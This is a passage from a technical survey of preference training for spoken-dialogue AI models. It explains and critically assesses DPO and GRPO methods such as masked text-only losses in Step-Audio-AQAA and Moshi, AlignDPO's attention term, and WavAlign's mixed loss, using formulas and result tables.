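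The thinker goes through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. It generates several answers to each prompt, and the team uses three kinds of judge to pick preferred and rejected ones. One is a language model that grades general answers for correctness, logic, clarity and completeness. Another is a language model that follows a scoring guide, which gives most of its points to constraints in the prompt, such as a word limit. The third kind is a set of fixed rules, used for constraints that a program can check.

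When the prompt is spoken, the candidate answers are still text and the same judges evaluate them, but the team compares them only with other answers to spoken prompts. Answers to typed prompts tend to be better, so pairing a good one with a poor answer to a spoken prompt would mostly teach the model about that gap. Using only spoken prompts keeps the difference within each pair small enough to learn from. This is a sensible response to the drop in performance on spoken input that frozen models showed in the previous section, although the paper doesn't compare it with mixed pairs.

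DPO raised scores on some spoken question sets, from 82.40 to 84.65 on MMSU, which tests knowledge, and from 73.96 to 75.77 on SD-QA, which includes different accents. Refusals of harmful requests stayed at 99.81%, which left almost no room to improve. On typed prompts, the largest improvement was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 60.04 to 64.51. Instruction-following scores barely changed, rising from 83.62 to 83.70 on one test and from 31.67 to 31.83 on another. Bai and colleagues present this as progress towards stricter compliance, but the gains are too small to support that claim, even though two of the three judges were meant to check instruction following.

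None of the criteria listed for these judges concerns the speaking instruction, which the thinker learned to write from examples of empathetic dialogue. The talker has no preference stage. It goes through general training and then supervised fine-tuning on the assistant's voice. To get enough expressive examples in that voice, the team converted performances from films and other recordings to sound like the assistant.

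Still, the design lets preference training affect delivery in a way that Qwen3-Omni's does not. A speaking instruction is text, so a judge who can only read could prefer "gentle and unhurried" to "bright and excited" for a user who sounds upset, and DPO could train the thinker on that preference. This would work only if the judge knew how the user sounded and the talker followed the instruction.

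The thinker also sometimes misjudges the user. When asked directly, it identified emotion correctly 79.6% of the time and gender 98.2% of the time. In the reasoning it writes before a reply, accuracy fell to 72.8% for emotion and 89.3% for gender. If these errors lead to a wrong instruction, a talker that follows instructions well will still carry it out convincingly. Written instructions are also too coarse to convey the exact movement of a user's pitch or a slight hesitation, as the team acknowledges.

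### How DPO works inside a speech decoder

The Qwen reports describe the talker's DPO in a few sentences. Papers on speech synthesis, a task close to the talker's, describe the same kind of training in more detail.

*JoyVoice* (JD's Speech Team, 2025), which describes the architecture that JoyAI-Talker's talker follows, uses the simplest rule for choosing pairs. The model reads a text aloud several times, and a speech recogniser transcribes each attempt. Attempts with no wrong characters are preferred and the rest are rejected, and the team trains on every pairing of a preferred attempt with a rejected one. If seven out of ten attempts have no errors, the text gives 21 pairs. If all ten have no errors, it gives none, so training concentrates on texts the model sometimes gets wrong. The rule checks only the words, so a flat reading counts as preferred if they are all correct.

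In the reported results for a two-stage version of JoyVoice, the error rate fell from 1.13% to 0.73% in Chinese, from 1.75% to 1.45% in English, and from 6.07% to 5.56% on difficult sentences. The voice was also at least as close as before to the sample the model was copying.

*Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues at Mistral AI, 2026) applies preference training separately to the words and the acoustic detail. Its synthesiser describes each 80-millisecond frame with one semantic token, which carries most of the content, and 36 acoustic values. A large network predicts the semantic tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words. A smaller network generates the acoustic values by flow matching. It starts from random noise and moves the 36 numbers towards values that fit the frame over eight steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed of the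 move. The system then rounds each number to one of 21 levels.

Ordinary DPO works for the semantic tokens because the model gives each of them a probability. Flow matching gives no such probability directly, so the team uses the network's prediction error instead. If the network predicts the right velocity for a recording with little error, that recording fits what the network would generate. With the symbols adapted to the ones used earlier, the acoustic loss is

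$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ac}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\gamma_{\text{ac}}\,(D_\theta - D_{\text{ref}})\big)\big]$$

$$D_\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N^+} \big\| v_\theta(a_i^+, t_i) - u_i^+ \big\|^2 \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N^-} \big\| v_\theta(a_i^-, t_i) - u_i^- \big\|^2$$

$a_i^+$ is frame $i$ of the preferred recording after mixing with noise, and $t_i$ is the mixture's position between noise and finished sound. The network predicts the velocity $v_\theta$, and the correct velocity is $u_i^+$. $N^+$ is the number of frames, and the symbols with a minus refer to the rejected recording. $D_\theta$ is the error on the preferred recording minus the error on the rejected one, and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the frozen reference model. Training lowers the loss by making $D_\theta$ smaller than $D_{\text{ref}}$, which means the network's error on the preferred recording, relative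 to its error on the rejected one, is lower than the reference model's.

Each frame gets its own random $t_i$, but the model and the reference use the same $t_i$ and the same noise, so that a difference between them can't come from one having an easier draw. In the team's tests, dividing the sums by the length of the preferred recording made training unstable.

The full preference loss adds the semantic and acoustic terms with equal weight, but uses $\gamma = 0.1$ for semantic tokens and $\gamma = 0.5$ for acoustic values. The team chose these values because training was sensitive to the acoustic term. In DPO, $\gamma$ sets both how strongly a preference pair affects training at the start and how soon that effect fades, so the larger value does not simply make the acoustic term five times as important. The factor $\gamma\,\sigma(-\gamma\Delta)$ in the DPO gradient shows both effects, where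 $\Delta$ is again the improvement over the reference.

| Improvement $\Delta$ | Factor with $\gamma = 0.1$ | Factor with $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

The higher constant gives a preference pair five times as much influence at first, but that influence fades much sooner, which keeps the acoustic network closer to where it started. One improvement is measured in log-probability and the other in squared error, so the constants alone can't show which side training changes more.

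Each term also has its own factor, so an obvious acoustic difference doesn't switch off the semantic signal, as it could in a single DPO loss over all the tokens.

For the preference data, a language model wrote varied texts that continue or answer a recorded voice sample, and the synthesiser read each one several times. The team then chose preferred and rejected readings by word error rate, similarity to the sampled speaker, steady loudness, the automatic naturalness score UTMOS-v2, and other ratings from a language model. These criteria cover more aspects of the voice than Qwen2.5-Omni's two measures, but they still concern how well the synthesiser reads a given text.

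The training was deliberately light, with a very low learning rate, a single pass through the data, and the original training objective on high-quality speech mixed in. The speech became more robotic with longer training on synthetic data. This fits the concern that listeners can like a decoder's speech less even as its scores on automatic measures improve, though the paper gives no figures for the effect.

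| Test | Word error rate before DPO | After DPO | Naturalness score before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.08% | 0.83% | 3.05 | 3.12 |
| French | 5.01% | 3.22% | 2.76 | 2.83 |
| English | 0.84% | 0.63% | 4.25 | 4.30 |
| Hindi | 3.39% | 4.99% | 3.43 | 3.56 |

Eight of the nine languages improved, and the model skipped fewer words and faded in volume less often. Similarity to the speaker hardly changed, although improving it was one of the two stated aims. In Hindi, word errors rose by nearly half, even though the naturalness score rose more than in any other language. The same automatic measures had helped choose the winners, so some improvement on them is to be expected. The team found that UTMOS tracks human preference only weakly. Its listening tests compare the finished system with competitors' products, so they don't show whether people prefer the voice after DPO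 to the voice before it.

### Tying the preference loss to the text

All these methods reward correct reading but give the decoder no guidance on tracking its position in the text. *AlignDPO* (Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues, 2026) adds that guidance. "Alignment" in the title refers to matching positions in the text with positions in the speech, not to alignment with human values.

As the decoder generates each speech token, its attention heads weight the earlier parts of the sequence. When the decoder reads a text aloud well, the attention of a few heads moves steadily through the text from left to right. Zhou and colleagues found three such heads in their model. When the attention of these heads shifts to the wrong part of the text, the decoder can skip a word, repeat one or add one that isn't there.

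The added term measures how well a head keeps its place:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}}(y^+), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}} = -\frac{1}{L}\log \sum_{\pi} \prod_{k=1}^{M} A_{k,\pi_k}$$

$A_{k,j}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to text symbol $j$ while the model generates speech token $k$, for $L$ text symbols and $M$ speech tokens. Each $\pi$ is a path through the text symbols in order that skips none of them, with an extra blank position for speech tokens that match no symbol. The sum covers all these paths, so nobody has to mark when each word begins. The loss is low when most of the attention lies along these paths. The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.1, keeps this term small relative to the preference loss.

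The team applied the term only to the preferred recordings. In a rejected recording, the decoder may have skipped or repeated words, so aligning the recording with the full text in order would teach the model a false match between the text and the speech.

They tested this on a 530-million-parameter model with 156,000 automatically chosen pairs. The table gives results for 706 English sentences from Seed-TTS-Eval.

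| Training | Word error rate | Sentences flagged for wrong content | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14.2% | 29.75% | 4.39% |
| DPO | 7.0% | 15.01% | 1.42% |
| DPO with the added term | 5.2% | 11.33% | 0.57% |

Ordinary DPO accounts for most of the improvement. It hardly changed where the three heads attend when the model processes a correct recording, so it must have worked mainly by other means. The further gain from the added term is statistically significant for flagged sentences (p = 0.026), though not by a wide margin, and about half of the detector's flags are wrong. But people who checked about 53 clips from each system found errors in 24, 10 and 5 of them, in the same order as in the table. The team also scored the systems with a different tool from the one it used to choose pairs, which makes the results less circular than Voxtral's.

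Zhou and colleagues also tried applying the term throughout supervised training instead, but this didn't help. The attention heads focused very sharply on the wrong places, and the detector still flagged 28.61% of sentences. Restricting the term to preferred recordings was important on 500 long and difficult texts, where word error was 29.7% with DPO alone, 27.0% with the term added, and 30.2% when they applied the term to rejected recordings too.

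Fifteen listeners compared sentences that both systems had read correctly. They preferred the version with the added term 46.0% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.6% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. So in this experiment, greater accuracy didn't make the voice sound less natural. But the experiment tested only one small model, which started with far more errors than Qwen2.5-Omni's talker, so a stronger decoder may gain less.

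### Judging the whole spoken reply

Separate training has practical advantages. The Qwen2.5-Omni team wanted to keep text and speech learning from disrupting each other, and Bai and colleagues value being able to upgrade one module without retraining the rest. Automatic checks of a reading also make it practical to produce many preference pairs. The results above are good when judged by how accurately the words are spoken.

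But some faults come from how the text and the voice combine. Suppose a passenger asks about a flight home for a funeral. The thinker writes that the flight is cancelled and the next seat is on Thursday, and the talker reads this in a cheerful voice. A judge reading the text would find the answer correct and complete, and a recogniser checking the speech would find no errors. The passenger would still object. Gentler wording from the thinker or a quieter tone from the talker could have prevented this, but neither module gets a training signal to make that change.

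The same thing happens with text that is awkward to say. If the thinker writes a dose as "2.5 mg b.i.d." and the talker stumbles over it, the talker's training can penalise the stumble but can't teach the thinker to write "two and a half milligrams twice a day", because the text is fixed in every preference pair used to train the talker.

A preference about the finished audio could reach both modules. With a reward $R$ for the whole spoken reply, and $\ell^T$ and $\ell^S$ as before for the log-probabilities of the text and the speech, the standard rule for raising the expected reward is

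$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\big(\nabla_\theta \ell^T + \nabla_\theta \ell^S\big)\big]$$

Both modules can be trained on the same score, with each adjusting its own choices. No gradient has to pass through the text between them, so Qwen3-Omni's looser connection doesn't prevent this. The separate training described here does, because each module has its own reward: $\ell^T$ is paired with a score for the text and $\ell^S$ with a score for the reading, and nothing scores the combination.

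A shared reward requires audio as well as text for every sample, and a judge that can hear tone. A single score also can't identify which module made an error, so a mispronounced name would penalize the text module for a well-written sentence until enough samples averaged the effect out.

There is some evidence from within the speech decoder that training two stages jointly can help. JoyVoice has two versions, one in which the token predictor and the acoustic stage are trained separately and one in which the acoustic loss adjusts both. At 12.5 tokens a second, the joint version had an error rate of 1.63% on English, against 2.19% for the separate one, and 6.07% against 6.98% on difficult sentences. Both versions used supervised training on recordings, without preferences or a thinker, so the result is only suggestive for a full voice model.

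Bai and colleagues plan joint reinforcement learning for speech and text, and their large-scale reinforcement learning was still in progress when they published. Beyond the usual work on keeping speech and text consistent, they aim for more stable reasoning, complex instruction following and tool use by voice. These three aims concern what the assistant does rather than how it sounds.

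## One model for text and speech: limiting the preference loss to text tokens

In a thinker-talker model, different networks produce the words and the voice, so developers can train them separately. Interleaved and parallel models don't have this separation. In an interleaved model, the same weights predict the text token "eight" and the speech tokens that pronounce it, so developers can't align the text by training only one module. They can still use a masked preference loss that counts only the text tokens.

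### How the masked loss works

Each training example needs a spoken question and two spoken answers. In the simplest version, the model samples both answers, each as a single sequence of text and speech tokens. A judge scores the answers, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer.

Both answers then go through the model and the frozen reference model, each of which assigns a probability to every token. A token's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the reference's. It is positive if training has made the token more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

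Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in each answer, whereas the masked version adds up only those of the text tokens. Both versions then multiply the difference between the two answers' totals by the strength constant $\gamma$ to get the margin used in the loss, and the gradient updates the shared weights.

In *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025), a team at the Chinese company StepFun gives the formula. With the symbols adapted to the ones used earlier, it is

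$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\gamma\,(s^+ - s^-)\big)\big]$$

$$s^{\pm} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y^{\pm}|} \mathbb{1}\big[y_t^{\pm} \notin \mathcal{A}\big]\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^{\pm} \mid x, y_{<t}^{\pm})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^{\pm} \mid x, y_{<t}^{\pm})}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of speech tokens. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a text token and 0 for a speech token, so $s^+$ and $s^-$ are sums over only the text tokens in the preferred and rejected answers. The speech tokens don't count toward these sums but stay in the context $y_{<t}$.

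Suppose that partway through training, with $\gamma = 0.1$, the log-ratios for one pair of answers add up as follows.

| | Text tokens | Speech tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | +2 | −30 | −28 |
| Rejected answer | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| Preferred minus rejected | +3 | −25 | −22 |
| Margin, after multiplying by 0.1 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −2.2 |

The preferred wording has become more likely and the rejected wording less likely, so the masked margin is positive, at +0.3. Including the speech tokens changes the margin to −2.2, as if the model had got this pair badly wrong.

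A small change in the speech can do this. Step-Audio-AQAA uses about 42 speech tokens a second, so a five-second answer has about 208. A total of −30 over those tokens means that each one is, on average, only about 13% less likely than in the reference model.

The margin also determines how much the pair affects training, through the factor $\gamma\,\sigma(-\gamma\Delta)$ in the DPO gradient. This factor is 0.090 with all the tokens and 0.043 with the mask. In both cases DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so the negative margin doesn't train the model against the better wording. But it roughly doubles the pair's weight in the gradient, and most of the resulting update goes to speech tokens that may not have affected the judge's choice.

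If the speech totals were swapped, with −5 for the preferred answer and −30 for the rejected one, the full margin would be +2.8 and the factor would be 0.006, so the model would learn very little about the text from the same judgment. With the mask, the factor is 0.043 in both cases.

### Masked DPO in Step-Audio-AQAA

Step-Audio-AQAA, a model with 130 billion parameters, alternates between ten text tokens and 15 speech tokens. The speech tokens last about a third of a second, while ten text tokens hold roughly three seconds of English speech, so the text is generated well ahead of the voice. The model relies heavily on that text. In a separate test of supervised training, a version that generated only speech tokens scored 1.72 for chat, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 4.03 for the version with the usual mixture. Training the text tokens is therefore a sensible way to improve the spoken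 words.

The team first fine-tuned the model on spoken questions with text answers, some with synthetic speech. When it then applied DPO to all tokens, the text and audio in some answers no longer matched. The team suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to generate speech tokens, so it excluded those tokens from the loss in later training. The paper is useful as a report of what went wrong in practice, but it gives no figures for the mismatch and doesn't compare the finished model with one that skipped DPO, so we don't know how much excluding the speech tokens helped.

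DPO also had only a small part in the final model, which is a weighted average of the parameters of three versions:

$$W = \frac{5\,W_{1} + 5\,W_{2} + W_{\text{DPO}}}{11}$$

$W_1$ comes from the first round of supervised training and $W_2$ from the second, which stabilised the interleaved format and strengthened particular skills such as singing. The second round also damaged some other abilities, so the team started DPO from $W_1$.

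Because both later versions started from $W_1$, we can write them as $W_2 = W_1 + \delta_2$ and $W_{\text{DPO}} = W_1 + \delta_{\text{DPO}}$, where each $\delta$ is the change that training made. The average then becomes

$$W = W_1 + \tfrac{5}{11}\,\delta_2 + \tfrac{1}{11}\,\delta_{\text{DPO}}$$

So the final model keeps about 45% of the change from the second supervised round and 9% of the change from DPO. It may keep more or less than 9% of DPO's benefit, because a model's behaviour doesn't vary in proportion to its weights. But with so little of the DPO change kept, the model's results are weak evidence for masked DPO. Human evaluators rated Step-Audio-AQAA above Kimi-Audio and Qwen-Omni in seven of nine categories, all except singing and following voice instructions, but most of that lead could come from the base model and the supervised training.

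### Preference pairs from live conversations with Moshi

Wu and colleagues at Kyutai tested a text-only loss much more thoroughly on Moshi, the parallel model described earlier. They released Moshi to many users, who could talk to it about anything. A speech recogniser transcribed the conversations and recorded when each word began and ended. A language model, Mistral Large 2, then rated Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, instruction following, tone, interruptions and failure to respond.

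A reply with a low rating became the rejected answer in a pair. If the content was the problem, Mistral Large 2 wrote a better reply, with as few changes as possible if the original could be saved. An example in its instructions changes "There are 17 ounces in a pound" to "There are 16 ounces in a pound". If Moshi had talked over the user, the preferred version started after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, the preferred version contained an answer. The team also used a program to detect timing problems, because language models don't judge timestamps reliably.

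For privacy, the team discarded the users' recordings and synthesised their turns from the transcripts, keeping the original timing of the words. It also synthesised the newly written replies in Moshi's voice. The preferred answers in these pairs are therefore often text written by another model and voiced by a speech synthesiser, rather than samples from Moshi.

This produced 283,740 pairs, some of which came from the same conversation and overlapped. Removing the overlaps left 154,301, of which 57% had only a timing problem, usually Moshi's failure to answer. The final mix reduced the number of silences and contained 93,490 pairs. Of these, 73% had a problem with content, sometimes along with a timing problem, and 27% had only a timing problem.

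Moshi can learn from timing pairs through a loss on text tokens alone because its text stream has one slot for every 80 milliseconds, whether or not it is speaking. Delaying a reply by half a second adds about six padding tokens before the first word. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) describes how inserting the special text token that marks the end of padding forces Moshi to start a reply. Training only the text tokens therefore changes when Moshi speaks as well as what it says.

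### The text-only loss and its results

Wu and colleagues begin by splitting the probability of an answer into two factors:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(T \mid x, A, A')\;\pi(A \mid x, T, A')$$

$T$ stands for Moshi's text stream, $A$ for its speech tokens, and $A'$ for the user's speech tokens, which Moshi receives as input and doesn't have to predict. Moshi generates $T$ and $A$ step by step, so each token depends only on what is available by then, although the notation seems to make each stream depend on the whole of the other.

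In early experiments, using both factors made training unstable and gave poor results. Ideally, the team would have averaged over every way the speech could have sounded, to get a probability for the text alone, but there are far too many possibilities to compute. It instead kept the text factor, calculated with the particular speech in each pair:

$$\pi^T(y \mid x) = \pi(T \mid x, A, A')$$

It then divided each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length:

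$$\mathcal{L}^T = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\gamma}{|y^+|}\log\frac{\pi^T_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^T_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{\gamma}{|y^-|}\log\frac{\pi^T_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi^T_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $|y^+|$ and $|y^-|$ are the lengths of the two answers, and the team set $\gamma$ to 0.3. Dividing by length turns each sum into an average, so a long answer doesn't count for more just because it has more tokens.

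The team tested the result by asking Moshi spoken questions from three collections and scoring transcripts of its spoken answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.8 | 60.3 | 22.1 | 36.1 |
| Preference loss on text only | 30.0 | 62.3 | 25.4 | 39.2 |
| One preference loss on text and speech together | 24.9 | 60.0 | 21.7 | 35.5 |
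| Separate preference losses on text and speech | 25.4 | 58.7 | 21.9 | 35.3 |
| Preference loss on text, supervised loss on speech | 25.4 | 55.3 | 22.2 | 34.3 |

The text-only loss raised average accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and also raised scores on two safety benchmarks. All three versions with a loss on the speech tokens left Moshi slightly worse at answering questions than before. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because they chose the preferred answers for their content and timing, which doesn't guarantee better sound. A loss on the speech tokens would then train the model towards recordings that nobody had judged to be better.

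Another possible reason is that text and speech tokens compete for the same weights. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) reports a related effect at an earlier stage of training. In a model trained on interleaved text and speech, leaving the speech tokens out of the loss raised average accuracy on spoken questions from 42.4% to 51.8%, with the same data improvements in both versions. The paper attributes this to a conflict between text and speech tokens in small models. But the version with the higher accuracy only had to understand speech and answer in text, whereas a voice assistant also has to generate speech, which this change could make worse.

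The division by length seems to matter as much as the mask. When Wu and colleagues used DPO without it on the same pairs, the average was only 36.2%, almost the same as Moshi's before the training. Dividing by length keeps the margin small, so each pair keeps affecting training for longer. This may explain both the larger gain and why the length-normalised version's behaviour changed so much more in other ways.

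### Longer answers and fewer silences

The most obvious change is that Moshi talks more. Wu and colleagues counted the words it produced before its text stream reached 20 padding tokens. This count rises when Moshi gives longer answers or pauses less. They also trained separate versions on different kinds of preference pair.

| Pairs used in training | Number of pairs | Average accuracy on questions | Words before 20 padding tokens |
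|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1% | 20.8 |
| Better content, same timing | 30,045 | 36.7% | 26.5 |
| Moshi interrupted the user | 16,177 | 37.2% | 26.1 |
| Moshi failed to answer | 72,223 | 39.4% | 88.5 |
| All kinds, without overlaps | 154,301 | 39.8% | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2% | 51.4 |

Pairs that corrected the content of a reply improved accuracy by only 0.6 points. Pairs in which the rejected answer was a silence improved it by 3.3 points, more than the final mix did. Moshi may therefore be answering questions it used to leave unanswered, or talking long enough to reach the right answer, rather than learning better facts. The groups also differ in size, so this comparison can't settle the question, but the headline gain of 3.1 points shouldn't be read simply as an increase in knowledge.

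The drawback was what Wu and colleagues call a "runaway" speech rate. To limit this, the final mix has fewer silence pairs, and its accuracy is 0.6 points lower than with all the pairs. Even so, Moshi produced about two and a half times as many words as before. For the human evaluation, the team also set a padding multiplier of 2, evidently to make Moshi pause more.

In that evaluation, speakers talked with Moshi for four hours before preference training and four hours after. Other people then read the transcripts and rated them for coherence, engagement and relevance. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version scored higher on all three. In conversations of about 90 and 120 seconds, it was still more engaging, but with trade-offs in coherence and relevance.

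The preference pairs mostly dealt with the first bad reply in a conversation, which may be why the benefit was clearest in short conversations. The raters didn't listen to the conversations, so their scores can't show whether Moshi's voice got better or worse.

### How the speech changes when the loss excludes it

Masked DPO still changes the weights that an interleaved model uses for speech. If it makes the model more likely to write "I'm not certain" before a doubtful answer, the model also uses the changed weights to predict its next speech token, and the preference loss doesn't measure whether the speech sounds worse.

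Text and speech can overlap heavily inside such a network. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied this overlap by passing the vectors a model computes for speech tokens at each layer directly to the model's output layer. This shows which token the model would predict if the network ended at that layer.

In a three-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.2, the first and last few layers favoured speech tokens, while the layers in between favoured text. For 62% of the spoken words tested, the matching text token appeared among the ten most likely candidates at some point, although the model had never been trained in transcription. When the input was a recording of "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" also appeared in the middle layers, although the recording didn't contain it.

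In a model like this, a text-only loss acts on layers that the model also uses to process speech. Better handling of a written question may therefore carry over to a spoken one, but the loss can also disturb the voice. Sternberg and colleagues didn't study preference training, though, and the overlap varied greatly with the training recipe, so a developer can't assume that every interleaved model works this way. When they trained their own model, starting from a text model, the overlap was 49% with interleaved data for a third of the training, about 4% with none, and about 3% with interleaved data for five-sixths of the training.

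Moshi partly separates speech from text in preference training, because a text-only loss sends no gradient to the Depth Transformer, which generates the speech tokens. Wu and colleagues list a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the Depth Transformer, 200 times the rate for the Temporal Transformer. Because a learning rate only scales a gradient, the Depth Transformer's rate would matter only in the comparison runs that put a loss on speech.

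The Depth Transformer can still produce different sounds because preference training changes the inputs it receives. Its speech tokens go back into the Temporal Transformer at the next step, so a small difference can affect everything that follows.

Text-only preference training still changed Moshi's speech. Wu and colleagues compared the text Moshi generated with a transcript of what it said aloud, and the word error rate fell from 5.70% to 4.89% after the training. When they used the same preference pairs to train a version of Moshi with a slightly different female voice, the word error rate rose from 3.78% to 5.88%, and question answering improved by only one point.

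The speech in the pairs used the first voice, so the second model was learning which text to prefer in the context of a voice that wasn't its own. Wu and colleagues think this mismatch caused the trouble. The second model's word count before 20 padding tokens also rose from 19.3 to 91.3. In early experiments with a very different voice, training could fail altogether. Masking the loss to text tokens therefore doesn't remove the need for suitable audio in the preference data.

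Text-only DPO can also improve one aspect of a model's speech while worsening another. When Chen and colleagues applied it to the interleaved model VITA-Audio, the model's score for empathy in speech rose from 4.01 to 4.38, but its score for controlling acoustic qualities fell from 2.26 to 2.03.

After training only on pairs in which the preferred reply had better content, Moshi became worse at handling silence and sometimes produced noise, even though the loss included no speech tokens. Wu and colleagues found that their validation measures didn't always reveal such problems, so they also talked to the model themselves when deciding which version to keep.

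## What happens when speech tokens receive the preference loss

Masking speech tokens out of the preference loss keeps judgments about wording from affecting them, but it also prevents any judgment from improving the voice directly. To train for a warmer or clearer voice, developers would have to put the speech tokens back into the loss. *Step-Audio-AQAA* and *Moshi* both report worse results from trying this. In *WavAlign*, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing preference training with and without speech tokens on the same model. Other groups have improved their models by training speech tokens on preferences, so including these tokens in the loss can't be the whole problem.

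### How text and speech gradients differ

When one network produces both kinds of token, the text loss and the speech loss pull on the same weights. Chen and colleagues measured the two pulls separately. At each logged training step, they computed the gradient of the text loss, reset it, and computed the gradient of the speech loss. If we call these $g_T$ and $g_S$, the angle between them is given by

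$$\cos = \frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\|g_T\|\,\|g_S\|}$$

A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the text loss changes the speech loss by about $-\eta\,\|g_T\|\,\|g_S\|\cos$. The step also lowers the speech loss if the cosine between the two gradients is positive, raises it if the cosine is negative, and leaves it about the same if the cosine is zero.

The average cosine was close to zero, which is unsurprising because two unrelated directions in a space with as many dimensions as a network has weights are almost always nearly at right angles. But the cosines varied widely around that average, which means that some text updates helped the speech and others harmed it.

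In preference training, the text gradient was also much larger than the speech gradient, even though speech tokens far outnumber text tokens. This is probably because the gradients from hundreds of speech tokens partly cancel out, so the number of speech tokens is a poor guide to their share of the update. If the text gradient is three times as long as the speech gradient and at right angles to it, it accounts for 90% of the squared length of the combined update.

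Chen and colleagues argue that the speech gradient does damage even though it is small. The single score for a reply is applied to many speech tokens that had little to do with it. The resulting gradient averages close to zero but varies a lot from step to step, and they think this noise builds up until it disturbs the rhythm and timbre of the voice. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A small gradient with no consistent direction could also be harmless, and it did almost no harm in one of their training runs.

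### How well judges agree with people about sound

Training speech tokens on preferences also requires a judge that can rate how answers sound. Chen and colleagues compared five audio models with human raters as judges of spoken answers from VITA-Audio (an interleaved model) and Kimi-Audio (a parallel model). These two models each gave up to eight answers to each of 40 prompts, or about 320 answers per model. People rated the content from a transcript and the voice from the recording, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of answers to the same prompt matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

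| Judge | VITA-Audio, content | VITA-Audio, voice | Kimi-Audio, content | Kimi-Audio, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.699 | 0.294 | 0.700 | 0.505 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.623 | 0.201 | 0.573 | 0.230 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.583 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.539 | 0.234 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.383 | 0.098 | 0.455 | 0.195 |

Every judge was worse at ranking answers by voice than by content. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning in *WavAlign*, was close to useless for ranking VITA-Audio's answers by voice. The difference can disappear when answers to all prompts are pooled. On Kimi-Audio, for example, GPT-4o Audio's pooled scores correlated with people's at 0.660 for voice and 0.608 for content. But DPO and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the rankings in the table matter more.

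Part of the gap arises because the answers vary less in voice than in content. When people rated VITA-Audio's answers to the same prompt, the ratings had a variance of 1.07 for content and 0.39 for voice. Eight answers from one model can differ a lot in what they say and still sound much alike. A better judge would therefore solve only part of the problem, because it would still have few differences in voice to rank.

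Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, found a similar weakness in judging how natural recorded dialogue sounds. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five rated recordings as examples and then asked it to rate others. Its ratings correlated with people's at −0.05 on one collection and 0.14 on another. When the human raters were split into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.53 on both collections. Gemini did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.19, when it received a written description of features such as pitch, loudness and duration instead of the recording. This suggests that its main difficulty is picking out those features from audio, although its correlations were well below the human groups' with either input.

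### WavAlign's mixed loss

Chen and colleagues responded by training the two kinds of token differently. GRPO acts only on the text tokens, while supervised training acts on all tokens, so the speech tokens learn only by imitating example replies. The loss at training step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{T}_{\text{GRPO}}$$

At each step, the model generates four spoken answers to a prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the audio of each from 1 to 5. A badly spoken answer can therefore lower the reward for its words, even though GRPO trains only the text tokens.

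The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on how useful those four scores are for learning:

$$\lambda_t^{\text{raw}} = 0.8\;\sigma\big(k\,(R_{\max}-3)\big)\;\min\!\Big(\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{4},\,1\Big)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the best of the four scores and $\text{Var}(R)$ is their variance, which can't exceed 4 on this scale. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the weight rises as the best score passes 3. With $k=1$, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives these weights.

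| Scores of the four answers | Variance | Weight on GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

If all four answers are equally good, GRPO has no difference to learn from. If all four are poor, it would only be comparing bad answers. In both cases the model learns almost entirely from supervised training, which always keeps at least 20% of the weight.

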